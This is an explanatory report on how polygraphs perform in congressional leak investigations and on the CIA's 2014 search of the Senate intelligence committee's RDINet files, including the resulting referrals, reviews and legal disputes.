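A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while they answer yes-or-no questions. Examiners infer deception from these physical responses, which they expect to be stronger when someone lies.

In a common version of the test, the examiner compares responses to two kinds of question. One concerns the event, such as whether the person described the intercepted messages to a reporter. The other concerns a minor offence many people have committed, such as stealing something small from work. The theory is that a truthful person will worry more about the minor offence, while the leaker will worry more about the leak.

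Another version of the test looks for signs that a person recognises details known only to investigators and those involved. It would have helped little in 2002, because everyone at the briefing had heard the messages and CNN had then broadcast them.

A polygraph examination is also an interrogation. The examiner first interviews the person and may try to convince them that the machine will detect any lie, sometimes with a deceptive demonstration. If the machine records a strong response to a question, the examiner asks the person to explain it. An aide explaining a response to a question about reporters could reveal a whistleblower's identity or a line of inquiry.

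### How many innocent people would fail?

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the most thorough review in this debate. It bases its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes. The council found that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", but it thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in real investigations. General security screening is probably even less accurate, because its questions are vaguer.

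Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same physical responses as lying. The council cited evidence that this may happen to truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, which would be a serious problem for an aide already under suspicion. People who know how to manipulate their responses may be able to pass even if they are lying.

The council used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, to illustrate the difficulty. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which it said was higher than the research justified. Examiners can set a sensitive threshold, which catches more liars but fails more truthful people, or a strict one, which does the opposite. The table below shows the council's results, then applies the same rates to 60 congressional staff, one of them a leaker.

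| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail, out of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that the one leaker among 60 staff fails | 80% | 20% |
| Innocent staff expected to fail, out of 59 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a staff member who fails is the leaker | About 8% | About 46% |

At the sensitive threshold, about 16% of innocent people fail (1,598 divided by 9,990). Among 59 innocent staff, that would mean nine or ten false alarms. At the strict threshold, nearly all of them would pass, but the leaker would also have an 80% chance of passing.

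These figures apply only if the leaker is in the group. If investigators were right that the 2002 source was a senator, there may have been no leaker among the staff. Testing 60 innocent people at the sensitive threshold would still have produced nine or ten false positives.

An investigator could reasonably say that ten suspects are easier to examine than 60. The council also thought polygraphs probably have some value in deterring breaches and prompting admissions. FBI officials told the inspector general that more than half of the job applicants judged deceptive later confessed or made admissions. But some of those admissions may have had little to do with security, and a frightened person may admit to something whether or not the polygraph works.

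The council advised agencies to use a failed screening test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. Even that investigation could harm a committee, since nine innocent aides might come under suspicion, and perhaps lose access, in the middle of its inquiry.

Recent leak inquiries provide anecdotes but no better measure of accuracy. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) cites officials who said several dozen people were tested after a leak about weapons stockpiles. Two sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. If so, the leaker either wasn't tested or passed.

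AntiPolygraph.org says, in *FBI Director Kash Patel Orders Polygraph Dragnet in Hunt for Journalists’ Sources*, that there is no documented case of polygraph screening solving a federal leak investigation. It names three Reagan-era officials who it says wrongly failed such tests. The site campaigns against polygraphs, and agencies may not publicise their successes, so its claim is suggestive at most.

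### Is a polygraph a condition of access?

No secret programme is publicly known to require legislative staff to take a polygraph. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service listed such tests only as a proposal and noted objections to their cost and reliability. Its 2026 account of the requirements for staff access does not mention polygraphs.

The Pentagon has legal authority to give counterintelligence polygraphs to people with access to top secret information or special access programmes. According to OpenJurist's *10 USC 1564a*, that authority covers only the department's own personnel, its contractors' employees, people assigned to it and job applicants. A Senate aide who reads Pentagon secrets falls into none of these groups.

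In September 2021 the Pentagon also exempted professional staff of the defence and intelligence committees from a questionnaire that screens people for special access programmes, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The questionnaire asks about foreign ties, debts and past clearance problems. Security officials warned that the exemption would invite leaks, while the Pentagon replied that the staff had already undergone rigorous background checks.

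An unpublished requirement could still exist, since some rules for special access programmes are secret. An agency could also informally propose a polygraph as a condition of reading a particularly sensitive file, and a committee in a hurry might agree.

### Polygraphs in leak inquiries since 2025

Within the executive branch, polygraphs have become more common in leak inquiries. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it had begun using them to find leakers among its own staff (Jones and Singh, *FBI starts using polygraph tests in internal leak investigations*). In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), current and former officials described a climate of fear.

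Some of the questions reportedly went beyond leaks. The Independent's *How the FBI is hunting agents behind media leaks* cites a New York Times report that examiners asked a senior employee about negative comments on the FBI's director, Kash Patel. In May 2026 Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests". The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026) reports that people familiar with recent tests had told the Times that he did order them.

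Senior officials can also decide how much a result matters. According to Defense One (2025), officials said Patel granted waivers to two staff members who had not cleared their polygraphs, so they could receive high-level clearances. One was the FBI's liaison with Congress. Waivers can be sensible, given how often truthful people fail, but they also let an agency excuse a poor result from an ally and act on the same result from a critic.

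The practice has continued to spread. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, September 2026) reported on tests of the staff who support the country's most senior military officers. By November the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with polygraphs, according to *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). None of these reported inquiries appears to have tested a member of Congress or a congressional aide.

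## What did the CIA do to the Senate committee's computers?

Over about a week in January 2014, CIA employees searched the files of Senate aides who were investigating the agency, checked which documents the aides had opened or printed, and read some of their emails. The CIA could do this without asking the aides because they were working on its computers. By contrast, the FBI had to ask senators and their aides for records of their contacts with reporters in 2002.

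The most detailed accounts come from two internal CIA investigations, which reached opposite conclusions. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the shared drive of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI). A board appointed by the CIA's director then cleared the employees in its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015). The CIA blacked out most names in both reports, so many of the people involved are known only by their jobs.

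### Why Senate staff worked in a CIA building

The CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme began in 2002. In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the agency had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, offered the Senate intelligence committee the written cables instead, and two aides spent months reading thousands of them. Senator Dianne Feinstein (2014), then the committee's chair, said in her speech *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* that the cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

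The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's secure offices on Capitol Hill, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director by then, proposed instead that the aides read them in a building the agency leased in northern Virginia. The committee had warned that it would subpoena unredacted documents. These contained the real names of CIA officers and informants, intelligence from foreign governments and the locations of secret prisons. According to the CIA accountability board, the agency agreed to provide them to avoid a long court battle, on condition that the aides used a secure CIA reading room.

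Both sides made real concessions. The aides got access to millions of unredacted operational records, which the board called unprecedented, and the CIA kept control of papers that could have endangered informants if they leaked. But the committee gave up the protection of working on its own computers.

The CIA insisted on checking every document before release, both for relevance and for material over which the president might claim executive privilege, the right to withhold some internal deliberations. Outside contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times. Feinstein complained that the contractors would not otherwise have had access to such sensitive papers, while the aides who had to wait were already fully cleared. The contractor was Centra Technology, which also set up the computers under a modified $40 million contract, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made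 the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, which draws on more than 300 pages the CIA released after a lawsuit.

### How the CIA built RDINet

The computer network, RDINet, opened in June 2009. The CIA owned and ran all the equipment, and the aides could use it only inside the leased building. Democratic and Republican staff had separate rooms and storage drives. The Republicans soon withdrew from the review, so the later disputes were over the Democratic staff's drive.

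Feinstein and the committee's vice chair, Kit Bond, had set out their terms in a letter to Panetta on 2 June 2009. They wanted a stand-alone computer system with a drive "segregated from CIA networks", which only the committee's members and staff could use. The one exception would be the agency's technicians, who could not copy what they saw or share it with colleagues without the committee's permission.

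Panetta replied two days later. In his letter, as quoted by VICE News, he accepted a "walled-off" drive that only CIA technicians could enter without the committee's permission. He added that other CIA staff would still need to use the wider network, for example to load documents and review material the aides wanted to take away.

The system the CIA built was less separate than the letters implied. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that the Senate's files and the agency's files were stored on the same disks. Access lists, which specify who may open each file, kept the two sides apart. The documents were in a common database, and the CIA approved or denied the committee's access to each one. All users also shared an email server with no outside connection. Nicholas Weaver, a computer researcher who reviewed some of the records for VICE News, described the system as a "big common fileserver"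 that gave different users different permissions.

The CIA accountability board acknowledged that the common agreement had called for a walled-off, stand-alone network. It said the agency did not build one because it wanted to share documents easily, and that agency technicians "had full view of the entire network".

This design made it much easier to release 6.2 million pages, because the CIA could change a permission instead of moving files between two unconnected systems. But it relied on two safeguards that later failed. CIA technicians had to refrain from looking at the committee's files, and every permission had to be set correctly to keep the CIA's own documents secret.

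The CIA's Counterintelligence Center also monitored RDINet continuously, as it did other agency systems, and saved nearly everything users did on the Senate side. Each time aides logged in, they had to click past a notice saying their use "may be monitored" and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The accountability board argued that the aides knew, or should have known, about the monitoring, although it could not confirm that anyone had briefed them.

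The board had some evidence for this. It said monitoring had detected improper activity in late 2009 by an aide who later reported having had a camera in the secure building. The aide left the committee's team. In May 2010 another aide tried to get around a restriction on printing a sensitive document, and CIA staff reminded the team of the rules. These incidents are reasons for an agency to want to monitor such a system, but they don't show that the aides expected the CIA to use the monitoring to learn how they were investigating the agency.

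### The agreement nobody signed

An unsigned draft memorandum of understanding, dated 28 May 2009, would have let the committee keep a segregated drive and required its aides to store all their notes and drafts on the CIA's system. An undated set of operating procedures stated that whatever the aides wrote belonged to the committee and remained a congressional record. On 12 June, Panetta wrote to Feinstein that CIA and committee staff had agreed on procedures, but neither investigation could find a signed final version.

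The inspector general concluded that the letters still amounted to a "common understanding" that only technicians would enter the committee's drive, and only to run the network. The accountability board disagreed. It accepted that both sides meant to protect the aides' own work, such as drafts and emails, but said they had never agreed on what the CIA could do if it suspected a security breach.

The board was right that nobody had written a procedure for a breach. But its account of Panetta's reply quotes his point that CIA staff needed to use the network and omits his promise to limit access to the drive. As VICE News points out, Panetta also wrote that the two staffs could resolve any remaining security concerns between them. This suggested that the CIA would talk to the committee before acting alone, though it wasn't a detailed procedure.

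Both sides had reasons to leave the gap. The committee wanted to start reading, and the CIA wanted to avoid a subpoena. The board said the two sides chose to deal with problems as they arose.

### The documents that disappeared in 2010

The first serious problem arose within a year, in May 2010, when the aides noticed that they could no longer open some documents the CIA had already given them. According to Feinstein, CIA employees at the site first denied removing any documents, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving such an order.

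The CIA accountability board says the agency removed 926 documents in May 2010. Feinstein described two removals, of roughly 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in mid-May, which add up to nearly the same total. But if her dates are right, most of the documents had been missing for about three months before the aides noticed.

The CIA said that someone had mixed the documents in with released material through a clerical error, before they were checked for privilege. An aide objected that the committee owned anything the CIA had made available, even in error, and that the agency should not search or change the Senate side of the computer system on its own. The CIA refused to return the whole batch at once. After the White House reviewed the documents, the CIA returned most of them and withheld those it considered privileged.

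Feinstein took the matter to the White House counsel, and on 17 May the CIA's head of congressional affairs apologised. She says the White House and the CIA then promised no more unauthorised access to the committee's network and no more removals of documents. The board describes a narrower assurance, in which the White House agreed that the CIA should not have removed documents without notice and should not do so again.

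The difference became important in 2014, when the CIA was accused of looking at the committee's files rather than deleting them. The board noted that the CIA had continued to check the Senate side for particular documents after the 2010 dispute, sometimes because the aides asked. In January 2011, for instance, an aide asked a CIA officer to look for missing documents. These checks are weak evidence that the committee had accepted investigations into what its aides had read, because helping aides find a cable they were supposed to have is a different kind of search.

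### What was the Panetta Review?

While the CIA was preparing documents for the committee, Panetta asked for summaries of what the aides would be reading. A CIA team produced "weekly case reports", later known as the Panetta Review. Feinstein said the reports acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the CIA.

The team stopped writing the reports in early 2010. The CIA Office of Inspector General attributed this to a Justice Department inquiry led by prosecutor John Durham. Officials who spoke to VICE News said the real reason was that the team had found damaging discrepancies in what the CIA had told Congress. Both explanations could be true.

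On 9 November 2010 Daniel Jones, the main author of the committee's study, came across the reports while running a keyword search, according to VICE News. Nobody has established exactly which search terms he used. The CIA had given the aides millions of pages with no index, so at their request it had installed a Google search tool that indexed files on the network.

The tool was supposed to show each user only the files they had permission to open. The inspector general found that it had not enforced those permissions since its installation in November 2009. An aide's search could therefore return a document from the CIA's side, with no obvious sign that it had not been released. Jones copied the reports and shared them with four colleagues.

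The flaw affected both sides. In November 2012 an aide warned the CIA that the tool was indexing the Democratic staff's work and asked it to stop this, according to inspector general findings quoted by emptywheel (2015), a national security blog. CIA technicians corrected the settings in April 2013. The aide's warning makes it harder to believe that the committee's staff were secretly exploiting the flaw.

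Whether the aides were entitled to keep the reports is a separate question. John Brennan, who became the CIA's director in 2013, made the agency's case in a letter to Feinstein, which he later attached to a staff notice, *Message from the Director* (2014). Feinstein answered it in her speech.

| Point in dispute | The CIA's position | The committee's position |
|---|---|---|
| Did the CIA provide the reports? | Its delivery log had no record of them | Aides found them with the CIA's own tool, among documents it had made available |
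| Did the study's date range cover them? | No, the agreed period ended in January 2009 | Yes, the committee's requests had no time limit |
| Did the privilege markings matter? | Yes, a banner showed they were internal deliberations | No, the CIA had handed over thousands of documents with such markings |
| Could the CIA withhold them from Congress? | Yes, to protect confidential advice within the executive | No, Congress does not recognise that privilege for documents provided for oversight |

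The CIA has the better evidence on how the reports reached the aides. Its log did not list the reports, and the fault in the search tool is a simple explanation for how the aides could have found them anyway. Feinstein said the committee could not tell whether the CIA had supplied them deliberately, by accident or through a whistleblower. But the fault also supports the aides' claim that they had done nothing underhand, because they used the tool as the CIA had provided it and the markings would not have warned them that these documents were different. Neither side appears to have asked a court to decide whether Congress could keep the reports.

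### Why the aides took a copy away

Most of the reports disappeared from the committee's side of the network at some point after the aides found them. Feinstein believed the CIA had removed them in 2010 but said she did not know why.

The reports became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA sent the committee its official response to the finished study. The agency disputed conclusions that, according to Feinstein, its own internal reports had supported. The aides then printed part of the Panetta Review, blacked out the most sensitive names and places, and took it to a safe in the committee's offices. Officials told VICE News that the aides did not tell the CIA because they feared the agency would destroy the documents or cut off access to them.

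They had some grounds for that fear, given the destroyed videotapes and the documents that vanished in 2010. Feinstein argued that no law stopped the committee from moving a document from one secure place to another. But the 2009 letters called for CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the building. The aides skipped that check and did the redactions themselves. Feinstein said this respected the "spirit" of the agreement, an awkward defence because the committee soon accused the CIA of breaking the same agreement.

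### How the CIA became suspicious

On 26 November 2013 Feinstein wrote to Brennan asking for the Panetta Review. Senator Mark Udall, another member of the committee, mentioned it at a public hearing in December and wrote to President Obama about it on 6 January 2014. The White House counsel's office confirmed the next day that it considered the documents privileged, and on 8 January the CIA refused to hand them over.

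By then, a CIA official responsible for RDINet suspected that the aides already had the reports. The CIA accountability board gives three reasons: the committee had asked for a document it was not supposed to know about, a draft of its study used language very similar to parts of the reports, and an aide had claimed to have "seen the real response". The official also remembered that in April 2013 aides had obtained a privileged list of CIA videos and agreed to destroy it.

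These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the suspicion was correct. The CIA could have asked Feinstein how her staff knew about the documents, but according to the board, the official wanted to check first because a false accusation against the Senate would embarrass the agency. Over the next week the CIA carried out three "looks", as the board calls them.

### The first look: were the files on the Senate side?

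Two lawyers in the CIA's Office of General Counsel ordered the first search of the committee's drive. One decided on his own authority that he could order it, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General, and the other told three technicians to carry it out. The inspector general found that they entered the drive three times between 9 and 12 January. The CIA accountability board dates the search to about 9 and 10 January, though one participant remembered it starting earlier.

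A technician first searched the database of released documents for file names containing "WCR" or "SRT", abbreviations for the weekly case reports and the special review team that wrote them, and found none. He then used the Google tool with his administrator's access, which covered the whole network, and found matching files on the CIA's side and on an aide's personal drive. A further search found them on the Democratic staff's shared drive.

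To learn how the aides could have found the files, the lawyers then had technicians set up a "dummy" account with the same permissions as a Democratic aide and run searches from it, VICE News reports. Technicians also took screenshots of the folders containing the files. One participant told the board that he had expected to find that aides could open the files in their original location. He was surprised to see copies saved in an area meant for the committee's own work.

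The board says the search terms were meant to pick up only CIA documents, and that there is no evidence anyone opened the aides' emails or drafts at this stage. The inspector general reported that a technician opened a few of the matching files, but the board considered this unproven. The committee had allowed the technicians onto its drive to keep the network running. Even by the board's account, they used their administrator access for another purpose.

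The people in charge of the search also had a stake in the dispute. Officials told VICE News that one of the lawyers was Darrin Hostetler, who had led the CIA's side the previous summer in talks with the committee over its study. The board did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but it recommended that the CIA avoid having the same officer both run such a system and oversee its security.

### The second look: had the aides opened or printed them?

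On 10 January one of the lawyers asked the Counterintelligence Center to find out who had opened the reports between 2009 and the end of 2013, and whether anyone could have taken printed copies to Capitol Hill. The center could use activity records it had been collecting through routine monitoring, without searching the aides' drive.

The lawyer asked for records only on the folder containing the reports, and told the center not to go ahead if the task would reveal anything about other files on the aides' drive. In a later message he stressed that this was "not a fishing expedition into SSCI files". The CIA accountability board quotes these instructions at length. They are good evidence that he was trying to avoid reading the committee's work, but they do not settle whether he should have been examining its activity at all.

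It is less clear whether Brennan ordered the second look. The lawyer said that Brennan wanted to know for certain what the documents were and whether anyone had printed them, because he feared that someone had secretly taken copies out of the building. By the lawyer's account, Brennan repeated this in his office on 10 January, by phone the next day and in a doorway on 13 January. The lawyers told the monitoring team that Brennan had ordered the work. But the CIA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that he had ordered it or even knew about it when the lawyers made the request.

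The board thought the two men had misunderstood each other. Brennan had not realised what technical work was needed to answer his questions, and the lawyer had not realised that Brennan wanted to avoid intrusive methods. This explanation fits both accounts, although it relies heavily on what people remembered months later. If it is right, the CIA examined records covering more than four years of its overseers' activity without its director having clearly decided that it should.

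The records showed that aides had opened the documents. On the morning of 14 January, the CIA's executive director met other senior officials to discuss the first two looks. According to the board, everyone there either approved of the work so far or raised no objection.

### The third look: why did work continue after Brennan stopped it?

That evening Brennan learned how the CIA had been getting its information and ordered everyone to stop. He proposed a joint investigation with the committee instead. Despite the order, a different office continued the CIA's own inquiry.

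Part of the problem was that the contractors analysing the monitoring data had already gone home, and the order had to reach them through several managers. One contractor had been investigating whether someone had leaked the documents. He found no evidence of a leak and began to suspect the search tool, but the order arrived before he could test that idea. Another told investigators that on 15 and 16 January he was still receiving instructions to examine the data.

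The larger problem was confusion over what Brennan had stopped. His staff had asked the Office of Security, which protects the CIA's people and systems, to prepare for the joint investigation. On 15 January its head assigned the work to the Cyber Blue Team, a group of computer specialists. The CIA Office of Inspector General says the committee's security officer then told the Office of Security that Feinstein did not want a joint investigation for the moment. The head of security asked Brennan's staff for permission to proceed alone, but ordered the work to begin without waiting for an answer.

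There are at least two explanations for this. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), a one-page public version of the findings, says the Office of Security was unaware of Brennan's order. The CIA accountability board says the office's head knew of the order but thought it applied only to the joint investigation, so he could still examine data the CIA already had. The board's version is more plausible, because its members interviewed him and he had attended a meeting on the handover from the Counterintelligence Center. In either case, the office went ahead even though the committee had just declined to take part.

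The Cyber Blue Team was first told to conduct a full forensic examination of the Senate's systems. The head of security withdrew those instructions before the team had entered the committee's side, and limited the team to the monitoring data. But that data was detailed enough for the team to reconstruct aides' emails.

The team identified the aide who had first opened the reports and found that this person had accessed at least 166 files. Copies had gone to four other aides, starting on 9 November 2010, and someone had printed them. One contractor said the team had concluded that somebody went directly to the folder and copied the files, but he could not say how that person had found the folder. The faulty search tool would explain how. Even so, on 7 February the CIA sent the Justice Department a crimes report, a formal notice that the aides might have broken the law.

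### Which emails did the CIA read?

The accountability board said the Cyber Blue Team's report listed five emails, all written by one aide. The board described the emails as inconsequential and said they did not discuss matters of substance. It still accepted that reading them was improper, because they were the committee's own work and Brennan had told everyone to stop.

The search covered far more than the five emails that appeared in the team's report. According to the inspector general's summary, the Office of Security ran a keyword search across all the Democratic aides' emails on RDINet and then read some of them.

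The board may also have been too quick to call the emails insignificant. The inspector general's full report, as the board quotes it, described them as messages directing colleagues to review specific documents. Such messages could show an agency under investigation which documents the investigators considered important, even if they might seem trivial to a computer specialist.

### What Brennan told the committee

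On 15 January Brennan held an urgent meeting with Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican. He told them that CIA staff had found the Panetta Review on the aides' drive and that aides had opened it. He asked for every copy back. He also proposed that people with no role in responding to the committee's study carry out a full forensic investigation, with the committee's consent and its security director taking part.

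Feinstein and Brennan gave different accounts of the conversation. Feinstein said Brennan used the word "search", and that the search had covered the walled-off drive with the committee's internal work and communications. In his letter of 27 January, Brennan called it a "limited review" to find particular files and check who had opened them. He also wrote that Feinstein had said she was unaware that her staff already had the documents. In her speech, she said she had asked for a complete version of the documents because the committee had only part of them.

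According to the letter in the CIA staff notice, Brennan also told the two senators that he had suspended further inquiry until he could speak to them. He may have believed this, but the Office of Security was starting its own investigation that same day. Feinstein wrote to him on 17 January asking the CIA to stay off the computers while she considered the constitutional issues, and he agreed by phone the next day. VICE News reported that the Cyber Blue Team had carried out its examination by then.

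Brennan's disclosure left the committee with little idea of what had happened. In a letter to him on 27 March, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2014) was still asking who had first suggested the search and whether the CIA had read the aides' communications. It also asked whether anyone from the agency had entered the Democratic aides' office, which had a combination lock.

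## Was the CIA's search lawful, and why was nobody punished?

No court has ruled on whether the CIA broke the law when it searched Senate aides' files in January 2014. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation. The internal board that could have recommended discipline looked at only five employees and found that none of them was responsible for the reading of the aides' emails.

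### Two criminal referrals

Soon after the search, Feinstein wrote to Brennan alleging that it had violated the Constitution, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the executive order that governs intelligence agencies. David Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, reviewed her allegations and opened an investigation on 30 January. His office says it referred the matter to the Justice Department that day, though the accountability board gives the date as 3 February. The referral cited possible violations of the computer fraud law and of the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of communications.

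On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel, Robert Eatinger, sent Attorney General Eric Holder a crimes report about the Senate aides investigating the agency. Eatinger suggested that the aides might have broken the same computer fraud law by exploiting a software flaw to reach the Panetta Review. The CIA gave prosecutors this report and a complaint about its own officers within about a week of each other.

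Feinstein made the dispute public in a Senate speech on 11 March. She had been trying since January to settle it "in a discreet and respectful way", according to the Congressional Record (2014), but said that inaccurate accounts were circulating. According to EPIC, a privacy group, she accused the CIA of trying to intimidate congressional investigators by asking for an FBI inquiry into their conduct. She objected partly because the referral came from the CIA's acting general counsel. She told the Senate that he had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and that the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times.

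A criminal referral can harm an aide even if prosecutors never bring charges. The aide may need a lawyer, and an open investigation could raise doubts about the clearance their job depends on.

The CIA defended itself by saying it had to report the matter. The inspector general accepts in a summary that an executive order and a 1995 memorandum between the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies required the crimes report. This duty makes sense, because without it an agency could choose which suspected crimes to report to prosecutors, but it did not excuse the CIA from checking its facts.

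### What was wrong with the crimes report?

The CIA Office of Inspector General found no factual basis for the allegations. It said the two CIA lawyers behind the search had given inaccurate information to the Office of Security, which passed it to Eatinger. The Office of Security's limited investigation did not support the allegations. According to an account quoted by emptywheel, the inspector general also found no evidence that the aides had deliberately exploited the flaw.

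The CIA accountability board said the information given to the Justice Department came from the Office of Security's Cyber Blue Team, not from the lawyer whom the inspector general blamed. The board did not say that the information was correct. Feinstein pointed this out in January 2015, in a list of 15 errors and omissions she saw in the board's report, and complained that the board had never found out who misled the department.

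The error may have come from the team's reported conclusion that somebody had gone directly to the restricted folder and copied the files. Feinstein says the inspector general found that conclusion inaccurate. If it was the source of the error, the crimes report may have resulted from an honest technical mistake, which would weaken the charge of intimidation. But the CIA already had reason to consider an innocent explanation. The board records that, before the search, one of the lawyers was worried about how the CIA had configured the Google tool.

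Eatinger's role is also in dispute. The inspector general says Eatinger had already recused himself from matters concerning the interrogation programme and knew little about the details. Eatinger told the board that he had taken an active part throughout and recused himself only after Feinstein's speech. Neither account is reassuring, because either he signed a criminal referral on a subject from which he had recused himself, or he had discussed the search with the lawyer running it and then reported the aides to prosecutors.

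### Who reviewed the officers' conduct?

Brennan convened the accountability board on 6 August 2014, after the inspector general reported that two lawyers and three technicians employed by the CIA had acted improperly. He asked Evan Bayh, a former senator who had served on the intelligence committee, to lead it. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior career CIA officers, according to statements published by the CIA (2015). The board's findings were unanimous.

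Bayh had served on the committee, which gave the board some balance. But most of the board's members worked for the agency, and they had to consider what Brennan had told his subordinates to do. Bauer had a different possible conflict. Feinstein says he gave her the White House's 2010 promise of no further unauthorised access, and the scope of that promise mattered in the dispute he was later judging.

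| Question | Inspector general, July 2014 | Accountability board, December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agreement limit the CIA's access? | Yes, letters from 2009 created a "common understanding" | Not clearly, and nothing covered a suspected security breach |
| Did the officers have authority to search? | No, all five acted improperly | They acted reasonably |
| Did the technicians lack candour? | Yes, in their first interviews | The evidence did not support this |
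| Who supplied the crimes report's facts? | The two lawyers, through the Office of Security | The Cyber Blue Team |

The inspector general has the stronger case on the agreement. The office obtained operating procedures that allowed only CIA technicians to access the committee's drive, unless the committee or its staff permitted wider access. The board stressed that nobody had signed a final agreement. But the CIA later released a letter, apparently from Brennan to Feinstein in early 2014, offering to send her the "agreed-upon Standard Operating Procedures". If he meant the same document, the CIA's director considered its terms settled.

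The two reviews addressed partly different questions about authority. The inspector general's staff told the board that the five had no power to investigate anyone and that the technicians had gone beyond what such staff normally do. The officers replied that people often searched the network for documents and that the CIA had a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. One lawyer argued that this duty required him to search.

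The board asked only whether a reasonable person could have acted as the five did, not what the best course would have been. It called one technician's use of his computer permissions "arguably unorthodox". An officer can reasonably but mistakenly believe he has permission, so the board's finding is a fair argument against punishing the five but weak evidence that the CIA was entitled to search.

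The board was more convincing on candour. The inspector general said the three technicians had failed to mention the searches in their first interviews. Two admitted their actions when investigators confronted them with evidence, and the third declined a second interview. But the investigators had made no recording or transcript, so it is hard to show that anyone evaded a question, and they told the board that their questions were deliberately general. The lawyers had also spoken openly about ordering the searches, so the technicians had little reason to hide them.

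### Did the aides consent to monitoring?

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to intentionally intercept, disclose or use other people's electronic communications. The board said two exceptions protected the CIA's officers. One applies when a party to the communication has consented, and the other applies when someone acting "under color of law", meaning with apparent official authority, intercepts a computer trespasser's communications.

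The board based consent on the monitoring warning that aides accepted at each login. But it also said this consent did not extend to "the examination of SSCI work product", meaning the committee's own work, and it counted the aides' emails as work product. By the board's own reasoning, then, the aides had not consented to the CIA reading their emails. The board could still clear the five officers because it found that others were responsible, but it did not show that those others acted lawfully.

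It is also unclear how much the aides knew about the monitoring. The board pointed to earlier incidents in which monitoring caught committee staff breaking rules. Feinstein replied that the person with the camera was on loan to the committee from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that the aides' printing was never restricted. The Washington Post's *CIA finds no wrongdoing in agency’s search of computers* (2015) also reports that this person came from that office. Elsewhere in its report, the board conceded that aides might not have known everything the monitoring could capture.

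The trespasser exception fits poorly because the CIA had given the aides accounts and a search tool, and they were in the building by agreement. At most, the officers suspected the aides of reaching files they were not supposed to see. The CIA could call them trespassers only by relying on much the same accusation that the inspector general found baseless.

### Can an aide waive a committee's rights?

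Feinstein argued that neither a login warning nor a staff member could change an agreement that she and the committee's vice chair had signed with the CIA's director. She seems right about the committee's own rights. The operating procedures gave the committee exclusive control over its aides' notes and drafts, and an aide does not normally have the power to give that up for a Senate committee by clicking a button to start work.

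Panetta's 2009 letter, as Feinstein quotes it, limited access to technicians "except as otherwise authorized by the Committee or its staff". A CIA lawyer could argue that the aides authorised wider access when they clicked to accept the system's warning. But the warning was standard, and the aides could not use the system without accepting it. It would be odd if accepting a routine warning cancelled a limit that senior officials had negotiated.

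Feinstein probably overstates her case when she says the CIA had acknowledged that it could not electronically monitor the committee's computers. The passages she quotes from the letters restrict who could enter the drive and copy from it, but they do not mention security monitoring.

As the board describes it, the consent exception in a criminal case would require consent from a party to the communication. Aides are parties to their own emails, so an aide's click might count as consent and defeat a wiretapping charge, even if the CIA had broken its agreement with the committee.

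### What does "without authorization" mean?

The part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that the board quotes makes it an offence to obtain information from a federal department or agency by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. The inspector general's staff told the board that the officers had done this by breaking the common understanding with the committee. The board said it found no understanding that barred the officers from looking for CIA documents, and that the CIA had often done so without controversy.

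The 2010 dispute casts doubt on the board's claim that such searches caused no controversy. Feinstein says the CIA usually entered the committee's side only when aides asked it to. Even so, proving a crime would have been difficult. The CIA owned the network, and the technicians already had accounts with access to all of it. A prosecutor would have had to show that using those accounts for a forbidden purpose amounted to unauthorised access, and that the ban was clear enough for the officers to know they were breaking it.

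The case against the aides had similar problems. They used a tool the CIA had installed and accounts it had created, and saw files it had not meant to release. They were open to prosecution if going beyond what a computer's owner intended is a crime, but had a good defence if the crime requires getting past a barrier or ignoring a clear ban. The board resolved unclear rules in favour of the CIA's officers, and the aides could have asked for the same treatment.

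The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation in either case. The inspector general's summary dates the decision about the CIA officers to 8 July 2014, although a footnote in the full report says the department had lost interest by April. The department does not seem to have publicly explained why. An unnamed Senate aide said one reason was that the computers were on a CIA network subject to monitoring (Dilanian 2014, *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying*).

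### Why did no court hear the constitutional claims?

Feinstein said in her speech that the searches "may have undermined the constitutional framework" (The Washington Times, 2015). Her January letter had cited the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Speech or Debate Clause. The login warning would have weakened the Fourth Amendment claim because it denied users any expectation of privacy. The separation of powers gave her a better argument because it depends only on whether the executive may search the files of a committee that is investigating it, regardless of whether an aide expected privacy.

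Neither internal review set out to answer that question. The inspector general was investigating possible violations of two statutes, and the board was deciding whether to discipline five people.

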